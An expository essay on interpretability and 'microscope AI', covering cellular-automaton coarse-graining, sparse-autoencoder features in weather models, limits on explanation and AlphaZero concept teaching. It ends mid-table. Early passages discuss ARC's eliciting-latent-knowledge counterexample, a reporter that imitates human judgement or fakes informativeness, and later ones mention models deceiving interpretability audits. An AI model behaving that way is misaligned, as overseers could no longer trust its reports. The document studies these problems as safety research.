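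ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a contest proposal to train the reporter by rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's hidden state. This should penalize a human simulator, which bases its answers on the footage alone. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the hidden state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary as required but would carry no information about what had really happened. Where simulating a human is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating, so training might well find it first.

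EleutherAI, another research group, later started its own project on the problem. Its page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also describes a field with no surefire way to find out what trained models believe.

ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, but a partial one could still be useful. Researchers could stage thefts, tamper with the main cameras and record what really happened on a hidden one. They would then have correct labels for cases that fool an ordinary viewer, and a probe that had learned only what appears on the screen would fail on them. A probe that passed would deserve more trust, at least for the kinds of tampering the researchers staged.

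When a model simulates a known system, researchers can always get correct labels for the state itself. For rule 30, for example, a program can compute the true row at any step. Researchers may lack correct labels when the system's rule is unknown or the question depends on human judgement. Even with a perfect record of the simulated state, they may then be unsure whether they have read it correctly.

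## Finding regularities that the simulator does not represent

Scientists often want more from a simulator than its update rule and current state, such as a law about how large patterns grow, move or die out. Irreducibility doesn't rule out such laws. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little computation, and that science mostly studies these. But a simulator can work perfectly without representing any of them, so people may have to find them some other way.

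### Coarse-graining

One kind of pocket has an exact definition. A coarse-graining replaces groups of fine details with single summary values that follow a rule of their own. Let f be the system's update rule, x its state and P the summary. The summary works if there is a rule g such that, for every state x,

P(f^T(x)) = g(P(x))

The left side is the result of running the system for T steps and then summarising its state. The right side is the result of summarising the starting state and then applying g once. If the two are always equal, anyone who needs only the summary can discard the details at the start and apply g instead of running the system.

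One example is Rule 146, an elementary cellular automaton in which a cell becomes black if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001 (with 1 for black), and white otherwise. Its patterns look random. We can divide the row into groups of three cells and call a group black only if all three of its cells are black.

We can find g by working out when three neighbouring cells all become black, which depends on five cells in the row before. If those five begin with 100, the second neighbourhood begins with 00 and has to be 001, so the third begins with 01, which never gives black. If they begin with 001, the second neighbourhood already begins with 01. The five cells must therefore be 11111. So three black cells require five black cells one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Those nine cells are the group itself and the groups on either side. For the groups, three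 steps of rule 146 therefore equal one step of rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

Running rule 128 takes about a ninth as many updates, because there are a third as many cells and a third as many steps. Rule 128 also leads to a law that can be applied without simulation. Every run of three or more black cells loses one cell at each end per step, and no new run of that length ever forms. A run of 101 black cells will be down to three after 49 steps, regardless of the rest of the row.

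But the summary discards nearly everything, because seven of the eight possible groups count as white. In a random starting row, one group in eight is black. After three steps, one in 512 is black, and after six, about one in 33,000. From then on, the summary correctly predicts white almost everywhere, while the automaton keeps producing its random-looking pattern.

### What 240 coarse-grainings were worth

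The example comes from *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), in which Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules. They succeeded with 240, including many whose behaviour looks complex. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They did not know whether these 16 have no coarse-graining or whether a larger search would find one.

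They considered only one of the 240, rule 110, proven to be irreducible, because it is universal. Its coarse-graining is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in a starting row. If we call a group of five cells black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, we can predict exactly that every group will be white from the fifth step onwards, but this prediction is almost useless.

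Better cases exist. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that one could run rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells and ignore rule 110. The combined system is irreducible, yet half of it is easy to predict. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a less contrived example, a universal automaton with 14 colours. Its summary tracks three kinds of structure that stay in place, though the researchers had some freedom in how they completed the automaton's rule.

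The longer paper also distinguishes two ways of losing detail. The summary of rule 146 discards details that matter. Changing one white group into another can alter the pattern at ever greater distances, forever, but the black runs still shrink on schedule. Other summaries discard only details that soon stop mattering, by merging blocks of cells that lead to the same pattern after a few steps. These summaries lose nothing in the long run but compress much less. For rule 146, such a summary eliminates two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, and 652 of the 2,048 blocks of eleven.

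The most informative example is probably rule 184, a simple model of traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Summarising each pair of cells as empty, half full or full gives a pattern that follows an exact three-colour rule and shows open road, flowing traffic and jams. People hope for this kind of result from a coarse-graining, but rule 184's behaviour is already fairly simple.

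Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended these results by checking every summary that turns one elementary rule into another, for groups of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with groups of five or six, but none for the 16 rules that the earlier search could not coarse-grain. They left open how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any size.

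So the count of 240 exaggerates how much people can predict. An exact summary may contain very little information, and an inexact one may contain more. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, measured this with mutual information, the number of bits that one description reveals about another. For rule 162 they compared two summaries, each of which replaces pairs of cells with single cells:

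| Summary follows | Always correct? | Information after 4 coarse steps | After 10 coarse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | Yes | 0.28 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Rule 170 | No | 1.88 bits | 1.83 bits |

The figures are for stretches of six cells, whose own patterns carry about 4.3 bits. Rule 128 again describes black regions that shrink and vanish. Rule 170 moves every colour one place to the left, which captures the long-lived diagonal stripes in rule 162's pattern, but with some mistakes. Requiring exact laws would therefore exclude the rule 170 summary but keep the rule 128 one.

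### What survives chaos

Searches like these test one summary after another. Some AI alignment researchers have used chaos theory to argue that certain summaries should stand out in physical systems.

In a line of frictionless billiard balls whose centres are ten ball-widths apart, a ball that is slightly off course hits the next one slightly off-centre and sends it off course by about ten times the angle. Each further collision multiplies the error by about ten, so an error of a billionth of a degree grows to about a degree after nine collisions. Predicting where the balls will be much later would require more digits of their starting positions than anyone could measure. But the total energy never changes, so an error in measuring it doesn't grow.

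A forecaster who knows the energy, the number of balls and the size of the table can predict how the balls' speeds will be distributed. More detailed measurements add almost nothing unless they are precise enough for a full simulation. In a gas, the corresponding three quantities determine the temperature and pressure. The hope is that an AI unable to simulate every molecule would have to rely on the same few quantities as human physicists, who could then recognise those quantities inside the AI.

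A similar loss of information occurs without chaos. Suppose a function assigns a random 0 or 1 to every string of a million bits. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has less than a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions are this sensitive, so quantities that stay predictable from partial information are rare.

Critics have raised several problems with extending this argument beyond gases. The argument doesn't establish how many quantities survive, and a summary with nearly as many numbers as the gas has molecules would not be useful. One attempt at a general theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, so it doesn't apply to the finite number of trees or windows in the world. Many human concepts also don't look like conserved quantities. For example, people can ask whether an account of an ancient battle is accurate even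 if every physical trace of the answer has disappeared.

In the automaton rule 146, the length of a black run is easy to predict but isn't conserved. A search limited to conserved quantities would miss it, along with anything else that changes on a simple schedule.

### Regularities in the runs

If a network simulated the billiard table ball by ball and moved every ball correctly, the total energy would stay constant, as it does on a real table, without any number in the network representing it. Similarly, a network that applies rule 146 needs only the eight-entry table. Tracking the lengths of black runs wouldn't improve its predictions, so training would not reinforce it. A flexible enough probe could still compute the energy from the balls' speeds, but that computation would happen in the probe rather than in the network.

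The regularities appear when the simulator runs, so people can study it as they would study the system it copies. They can watch many runs, guess a law and test it on new runs, or they can recover the update rule from the weights and derive the law by reasoning, as in the argument about 11111. Interpretability provides the rule and makes the state readable, but people find the laws through ordinary science.

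A simulator can be much better to study than the system it simulates. Meteorologists can observe the atmosphere only where they have instruments, and they can't return it to an earlier state. In a simulator whose state they can read, they can see every variable at every step and restart from the same state with one thing changed. Hakim and Masanam ran experiments of this kind with moisture-free air in Pangu-Weather. AI weather models also need a fraction of the computing power of physics-based ones, so researchers can run many more trials.

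These advantages depend on what the original is. If it is a program, such as rule 146, people can already observe and restart it, and a network that imitates it will usually run more slowly. Studying the network instead is most useful when the original is slow, expensive, dangerous or hard to measure.

The search is hard even with a perfect copy. For groups of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways of labelling each possible group black or white. Song and Grochow estimate that trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years at a thousand per second. Their program finished on a laptop because it discarded each partly specified summary as soon as it broke the coarse-graining condition. Weeks and colleagues found another way to shorten the search, because informative but inexact summaries for small groups tended to indicate where exact, non-trivial ones would turn up for larger groups. Methods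 like these need many quick experiments, which a fast copy makes possible.

### When the copy misleads

A learned copy's mistakes can hide a real law. Suppose a network imitates rule 146 and gets 999 of every 1,000 cells right. A run of 101 black cells needs 2,500 correct updates to shrink to a single cell, so the network would make two or three mistakes along the way on average. Each mistake could split the run in two, and someone who studied only the network might conclude that runs break up at random.

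A copy can also suggest laws that the original doesn't obey, and its errors may be hard to see. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, studied Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. They tested it on shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another and curl into vortices. After one predicted step, the errors were invisible to the eye, but measuring the energy at each scale showed that the prediction had too little at medium scales and too much at small ones. A researcher who used Walrus to study how energy passes from large vortices to small ones would partly be measuring the network's mistakes.

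The risk is greatest for regularities that depend on details the model was hardly penalised for getting wrong in training. Pangu-Weather, for example, does not reproduce the butterfly effect. Any law found in a simulator needs to be tested against the real system, even if the simulator forecasts well.

### Making a network abstract

If a simulator doesn't represent regularities, researchers could train another network that has to, for example by giving it a bottleneck, a narrow layer that all information must pass through. If the network can keep only one bit for each group of three cells, training determines which aspect of the group that bit preserves, and researchers can then try to identify it.

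The result depends on the training target. If the network only has to predict its own future summaries, it can call every group white and always be right. Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude such constant summaries by hand, but the 01010 summary is nearly as uninformative. If the network has to reproduce every cell of the next row, it will keep details that matter now but may not matter later. A better target might be a summary that reveals as much as possible about the real system's distant future, which could be scored by mutual information.

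Wolfram equates finding a regularity with finding a reduced representation from which one can reconstruct the original. He trained an autoencoder, a type of network that typically has a bottleneck, on automaton patterns, but it predicted only the simple regions well. A bottleneck therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will find regularities people had missed.

The other way is to limit computation. Researchers could use unlimited data from the simulator to train a much shallower "student" network to predict many steps ahead in one pass. The student couldn't simulate, so it would have to abstract or fail. Both happened in the epiplexity experiments, where networks too shallow to simulate learned a great deal about rule 54 and nothing about rule 30. Researchers would then interpret the student instead of the simulator. Because the student would be less accurate, they would have to check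 whatever they found in it against the simulator's runs.

### Feature dictionaries in weather and physics models

GraphCast is roughly a student of this kind. It learned from 40 years of weather records that combine observations with the output of a physics-based model, and it advances the forecast six hours in one pass. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) infer from GraphCast's accuracy and speed that it must use some reduced description of the atmosphere. They looked for that description by training sparse autoencoders on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 internal layers. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point on the globe.

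Many features matched familiar phenomena, including tropical cyclones, bands of tropical rain, the heating of deserts and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow streams of moist air). One feature followed individual hurricanes across the ocean. Used as a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no missed storms and no false alarms. The best single unit in the network scored 0.01, so nobody would have found this dictionary feature by examining units one at a time.

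Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. The network may have inferred the ice from its effects on the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they showed only a correlation, and a feature that responded to polar seasons in general might look similar.

Researchers tested the hurricane feature by strengthening or weakening it at every step of GraphCast's ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. A stronger feature gave higher winds and lower pressure, and a weaker one did the opposite. Strengthening it by half made the storm grow without limit. With smaller changes, the storm kept roughly the same path, and wind and pressure stayed in physical balance. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature. It is less clear that the feature contains the physics of a hurricane, because later layers may have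 corrected inconsistencies that the changes introduced.

A dictionary trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had features with daily and yearly cycles. These cycles must have come from the weather data, since the network had learned nothing. But most of these features responded to fixed regions of the globe, whereas the trained network's features followed the weather. Some of the trained network's features still only traced the grid GraphCast computes on.

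Others have continued this work. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) uses a dictionary in which each feature has its own learned response curve, and concludes that physically meaningful abstractions emerge in weather models without being explicitly trained for. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) searches 3,589 features for cyclone attributes.

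The results for Walrus were much less clear. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald extracted 22,528 features from a middle layer and ranked them by how closely they followed enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of rotation in a fluid. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, but about a tenth of all the features had correlations unlikely to arise by chance, so enstrophy barely narrowed the search. Some features responded to the same structures in two different simulations early on, then stopped doing so as the flows developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable match between the features and standard physical quantities. They warn that this may be due to their methods, which covered only one layer.

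None of the phenomena that MacMillan and Ouellette identified was new to science. They hope that tracing how features interact will reveal unknown physical processes. The usual search method favours what people already know, because researchers rank features by how well they match labelled storms or a textbook quantity, or look at maps and name what they recognise. A feature for an unknown regularity would match no label, and could easily end up among the thousands that nobody can interpret.

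The coarse-graining condition suggests a way to search the unnamed features. Researchers could treat a small set of them as a candidate summary and check whether its values today predict its values several days later in real weather records. If they did so better than the standard weather variables, the features would be worth studying even if nobody could name them yet.

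## Explaining a single prediction made by simulation

People who use a simulator often want to understand one outcome rather than find a general law. An emergency planner might ask why a model predicts that a storm will make landfall at one town and not 200 kilometres further north. If the model simulated the storm step by step, an analyst could explain the prediction in several ways. A case small enough to check by hand shows how these explanations differ.

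### A black cell after three steps

Rule 30 sets each new cell to left XOR (centre OR right). Start with the seven cells 1110100, where 1 means black, and run the rule for three steps. The middle cell ends up black:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Step 2 | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Step 3 | | | | 1 | | | |

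This is the full trace, and anyone can check its nine updates against the rule. After 1,024 steps, the trace would have 1,048,576 updates. A reader who checked one per second would finish in 12 days and be sure that the cell is black, but would probably not know why a slightly different row gives white. A coarse-graining could shorten the trace, but nobody has found one for rule 30.

A list of the inputs that mattered is shorter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. In the example, the smallest sufficient reason is cells 1, 2, 4 and 5. If they hold 1, 1, 0 and 1, the outcome is black for all eight settings of the other three cells. That is a decent explanation, and it also covers seven other starting rows.

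For rule 90 at step 1,024, the list would contain two cells. For rule 30 at the same step, the list is probably long and would be very hard to find. Confirming that a set of 1,000 starting cells is sufficient could require checking 2^1,049 settings of the other 1,049. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction is harder than the NP-complete problems, under standard assumptions. They also prove that some lists are easier to compute for a model's behaviour over a whole dataset than for one prediction.

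A counterfactual identifies a change that would have altered the outcome. In the example, reversing any one of cells 1, 2 or 5 turns the result white. Finding the smallest such change is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so no known method is always fast.

A sensitivity map shows how much the outcome responds to each input. For rule 30, an analyst can make one by reversing each starting cell in turn, which takes 2,049 extra runs for 1,024 steps. In the example, the map would mark cells 1, 2 and 5 but miss cell 4. Reversing cell 4 alone has no effect because cells 6 and 7 are both white, which is enough to keep the outcome black. Reversing cells 4 and 6 together turns the outcome white. A map made by changing one input at a time misses inputs that can substitute for each other.

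Finally, an analyst could summarise many runs. Weather forecasters do this by starting a model from dozens of slightly different states and counting in how many runs the storm hits the town. They can use the count to judge how confident to be, and comparing the hits with the misses may show which starting conditions favour a hit. In rule 30 the comparison is almost useless. Exactly half of the 128 possible starting rows give black, and across all of them the colours of cells 2 to 7 have no correlation with the outcome, singly or in any combination. Yet in this particular row, changing either cell 2 or cell 5 alone would have changed the outcome.

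Apart from the trace, all these explanations concern only inputs and outputs, so they would be the same for a network that ran rule 30 and one that had memorised all 128 answers. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches a model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A sufficient reason can therefore be exactly right about a prediction while giving no information about how the network computed it.

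### The cell that always matters

Cell 1 is the leftmost starting cell that can reach the outcome, so, as noted earlier, reversing it always reverses the outcome.

A reversed cell can affect only itself and its two neighbours at the next step. Of those three, only the right-hand neighbour can still influence the outcome, because the others are now too far to the left. That neighbour takes the reversed cell as its left input, which enters by XOR, so it must reverse too. This repeats at every step until the change reaches the target. In the example, reversing cell 1 changes only the leftmost entry in each row of the table.

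The rightmost cell, by contrast, enters by OR, so reversing it has an effect only when the centre cell is white. The same condition applies at each step, and it holds in exactly half of the cases where the earlier conditions held. Over three steps, reversing the rightmost cell changes the result for one starting row in eight, and over 1,024 steps for one in 2^1,024.

For any outcome of rule 30, changing the leftmost input cell would have reversed the result. By the usual preference for small explanations, no counterfactual could be better, since this one changes only a single cell. But it doesn't explain why a cell came out black, because the same is true of every cell that came out white. Working out the result from the leftmost cell's colour also requires knowing the combined effect of the other 2,048 cells, and the only known general way to find that is to run the rule.

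Rule 90's shortcut gives a similar counterfactual, which does explain the outcome because only two cells matter.

### Sensitivity in chaotic systems

Weather variables are continuous, so analysts can use gradients instead of reversing inputs one by one. A gradient measures how fast the outcome changes as each input changes slightly. Computing it for all the inputs at once takes only a few times as much work as a single run.

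Over a long simulation, the gradient is a product with one factor for each step. If s₀ is the starting state and s_t the state after t steps, then

ds_t/ds₀ = (ds_t/ds_{t−1}) × … × (ds₂/ds₁) × (ds₁/ds₀)

In a chaotic system, these factors typically enlarge small differences, so the product grows exponentially. In the line of billiard balls described earlier, the gradient reaches about a billion after nine collisions. This gradient is correct, but only for changes far too small for anyone to make or measure. For a one-degree change in the first shot, it would give an impossible change of a billion degrees in the direction of the last ball.

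*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem in a simulated walking robot, in packed discs and in the training of neural networks. Averaging over many random runs made the robot's performance vary smoothly with its settings, but the variance of the gradients from individual runs still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Metz and colleagues point out that in such cases, changing the settings and rerunning the simulation can give a better estimate than computing the gradient exactly. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that in the common types of recurrent network, which apply the same weights at every step, gradients always diverge when the network's state settles into chaotic motion.

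AI weather models have nevertheless produced usable gradients over surprisingly long periods. Conventional forecasters use a separate program, an adjoint model, to carry sensitivities backwards through a simplified forecast, which works only for short periods. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's own gradients instead. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the ten-day forecast closer to the actual heatwave, which cut the error over the region by more than 90%. Pangu-Weather's forecast improved by a similar amount from the same adjusted state, so the adjustment did more than compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. Their 2025 study, described earlier, extended the method beyond 30 days.

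The adjustment shows which small changes to the estimated starting state would have led to a good forecast, and so where better measurements might have helped. But a ten-day forecast takes GraphCast 40 passes, and gradients over that many steps of a chaotic system should be hard to use. One possible reason they work is that GraphCast may lack the butterfly effect, as Pangu-Weather does. If so, its sensitivity map would describe the model correctly but misrepresent how the atmosphere responds to very small disturbances. For disturbances as large as today's measurement errors, the map may be a fair guide, since Pangu-Weather responded to those much as physics-based models do.

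### Whether a trace explains

Philosophers disagree about whether the full trace counts as an explanation. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau calls a system's large-scale state weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the small-scale rules and outside conditions. Such a state is not mysterious, because it follows entirely from the rules.

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys defines epistemic opacity relative to a person. A process is opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant to knowing its result, and essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible ever to know it all. People can check any one of rule 30's million updates but cannot grasp all of them together. A being with a much larger working memory might be able to, so the process might not be opaque to it.

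The opposing view is that someone who has the trace already has the explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) adopts a version of this view, in which people explain observations by finding and combining the mechanisms that generate them, without necessarily appealing to a general law. Rule 30's table and the starting row together form such a mechanism, and the trace shows it operating.

Others look for the causes that made a difference. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should let people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. By this standard, the leftmost-cell fact explains very little, since it answers only one such question about each starting row. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes removing from a causal account every detail that made no difference.

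Strevens's proposal suggests shortening a trace by working backwards from the outcome and keeping only the inputs each update needed. If either input to an OR is black, the other doesn't matter. In the three-step example, this leaves seven of the nine updates and five of the seven starting cells. Over 1,024 steps, it would probably still leave hundreds of thousands of updates.

The trace can reasonably be called an explanation, since it contains every cause. But users of microscope AI want knowledge they can apply to other cases, and a trace of one run is little help with the next starting row. A short sufficient reason is more useful to them because it applies to every row that shares the cells it lists.

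### Theorems about the length of explanations

Two recent papers set formal limits on explanation. Both measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program).

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with the model on at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a function that predicts the model's outputs. If that function matched the model on every input, its short program would also compute the model's outputs, so the model could not be significantly more complex than the explanation.

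The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, so an explanation could be far simpler than the model, wrong about a single input in a trillion, and still very useful. Rao also states a stronger result for functions whose outputs are random: any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. However, the counting argument in the proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, and standard data-compression results show that about 19% is enough to get three-quarters of the entries right.

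Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

prediction error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the true output, given the input

Suzuki and Wang measure the error as the number of bits needed to correct the model's predictions. The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning that a program can use it to compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. The inequality holds because the explanation and the corrections together are enough to reconstruct the true output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the output's shortest description. If the task is complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation must therefore be long. They conclude that people should settle for explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter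 to them.

Neither theorem does much to limit explanations of a simulator. A program that runs rule 30 for 1,024 steps is very short, so a completely faithful explanation can also be short, stating the rule and the number of steps. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result is no obstacle where a short program produces the true outputs, though they doubt that such programs exist for tasks like writing text. For a single black or white cell, their inequality requires nothing, because naming one of two colours takes only one bit.

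Rule 30 is hard to explain because of the time it takes to compute, and both theorems ignore time. Suzuki and Wang suggest future work on tasks with a minimum running time. A theorem about such tasks would be much closer to the argument about irreducible systems.

### Testing explanations against brute force

Another way to judge an explanation is by how much computation it saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy, but an explanation of how it works should allow a shorter proof.

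The networks turned out to have a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to most. The researchers used this knowledge to write proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some amount:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
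| Use most of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The networks' weights contain many small irregularities that seem to have no structure. Their effects mostly cancel in practice, but a short proof can't rule out that they all add up. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks.

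A network that simulates rule 30 could do extremely well on this test. If it applies the same layers at every step and every position, checking those layers on the eight possible neighbourhoods would prove that its predictions are correct for any starting row and any number of steps. This short proof would show why the network is accurate, but it wouldn't help a reader understand why one particular cell comes out black.

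ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes a related test, in which an explanation should help an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the alarm depends on these three conditions can estimate its probability, one in 10¹⁸, from a few million samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanation, which may be as long and unreadable as the network.

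The leftmost-cell fact passes this test easily. Reversing the leftmost cell pairs every starting row that gives black with one that gives white, so exactly half of all rows give black. An estimate from 10,000 sampled rows would typically be off by about half a percentage point. The fact therefore completely explains the average, even though it failed to explain a single outcome. For a single starting row, there is nothing to average, and ARC's time allowance lets the algorithm just run the network.

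So far, ARC has outperformed sampling mainly on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies plain layered networks with random weights. The paper's algorithm tracks how averages and correlations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder because they reuse the same weights at each step, as a looped simulator does.

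Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. One model, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC writes that merely matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

### Whether trained networks are themselves irreducible

Everything so far assumes that the difficulty comes from the system the network predicts. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that trained networks are themselves irreducible. In his view, training searches a huge range of complicated computations and keeps one that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than building orderly mechanisms. People may find pockets of reducibility inside the network, but no general account of how it works. If he is right, a network could be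 impossible to explain even when it predicts something as simple as rule 90.

Wolfram's evidence comes from grids in which each cell follows one of two automaton rules. The goal was to find a grid where a pattern starting from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps. A search randomly changed one cell's rule at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. It succeeded repeatedly, but most of the solutions looked complicated and accidental. A person can construct a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the search usually missed it.

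Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Cheng argues that if readable rules could fully describe a language model, the model would be equivalent to an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, and expert systems have proved much weaker. But people wrote those rules without a trained network to study, so the failure of expert systems doesn't show what rules people could extract from one.

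Several results count against Wolfram's claim. Gross and colleagues found the same method in all 151 of their networks, although each had started from different random weights. If training just picked up whatever worked, the networks should have ended up with different methods. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of a Sokoban network's planning algorithm and used what they learned to make it solve a board far larger than any in its training. Liu and colleagues influenced whether a transformer fitted ellipses or represented forces by changing how many past positions it saw. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) predicts the kind of general science that Wolfram rules out, though it describes the idea that networks contain understandable algorithms as a working assumption.

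Wolfram's experiments are also a poor match for these cases. Surviving for exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal with little structure to discover, whereas finding the largest of four numbers and planning a box's route both have natural methods. Wolfram judged the solutions mostly by looking at pictures, without the probes and interventions that revealed the Sokoban network's plans. Irreducibility concerns how work grows over long computations, but a single pass through a fixed number of layers is a short computation.

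ARC more or less fully understands some of the smallest networks in *AlgZoo*, with up to 32 parameters, but not the one with 432. For the 151 transformers, the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy much lower than the true one. The main method those transformers use is easy to describe, and Wolfram's picture fits only the irregularities that method doesn't explain.

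## What follows for microscope AI

If a model holds no insight that people can use without it, they have to run it on every new case and rely on its output. They are then using it as an oracle, an AI system that people consult for answers. A team could set out to build a microscope, discover that its network simulates, and end up with an oracle without having changed the network.

### What remains of the safety benefit

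The original proposal protects people in two ways: the model takes no actions, and people don't have to believe its outputs. An oracle keeps the first protection but loses most of the second.

Suppose the managers of a reservoir use a simulator of the river to decide when to release water. They choose the questions, they can compare its answers with river gauges, and only they can open the gates. But if they can't say why a release schedule should prevent a flood, they have to judge it by the simulator's track record, which is a poor guide to a flood larger than any on record. The problem gets worse if they score 10,000 schedules and adopt the one that scores highest. Some schedules will score well only because the simulator is wrong about them, and picking the top score favours those schedules. The simulator's errors might then largely determine which schedule the managers use, even though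 they chose the question and took the action themselves.

Recovering the update rule can restore some of the lost protection. People can write the rule as an ordinary program, check it line by line and run it instead of the network. They still have to compute every case, but they no longer have to trust a network they can't read. This works best when the rule is short and the starting state is known.

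Interpretability can also help people check an oracle. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four uses for interpretability, and Olah ranked auditing first. In an audit, developers look inside a model before deploying it, and start again if it has learned the wrong thing. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively deceiving the interpretability tools. A simulator that repeats one simple step leaves people little to learn, but it may be unusually easy to audit, because checking that step checks the whole simulation. This could make it a safer oracle.

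Olah put most of his hopes in the other uses of interpretability, but thought a coalition of developers with a strong lead might be able to rely on microscopes for some time. If a microscope turns out to be an oracle, the coalition would gain less safety by giving up agents.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Some of the best evidence that people can learn something new from a network comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

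They represented a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those at the same depth in a worse line. The researchers solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The result is a simple direction along which the preferred line never scores below the worse one. The inequality was reversed to find things that AlphaZero tries to avoid.

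Most of the directions they found were no use for teaching. To filter the directions, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations on human games could reconstruct these directions about as well as activations on AlphaZero's own games, or better.

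Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
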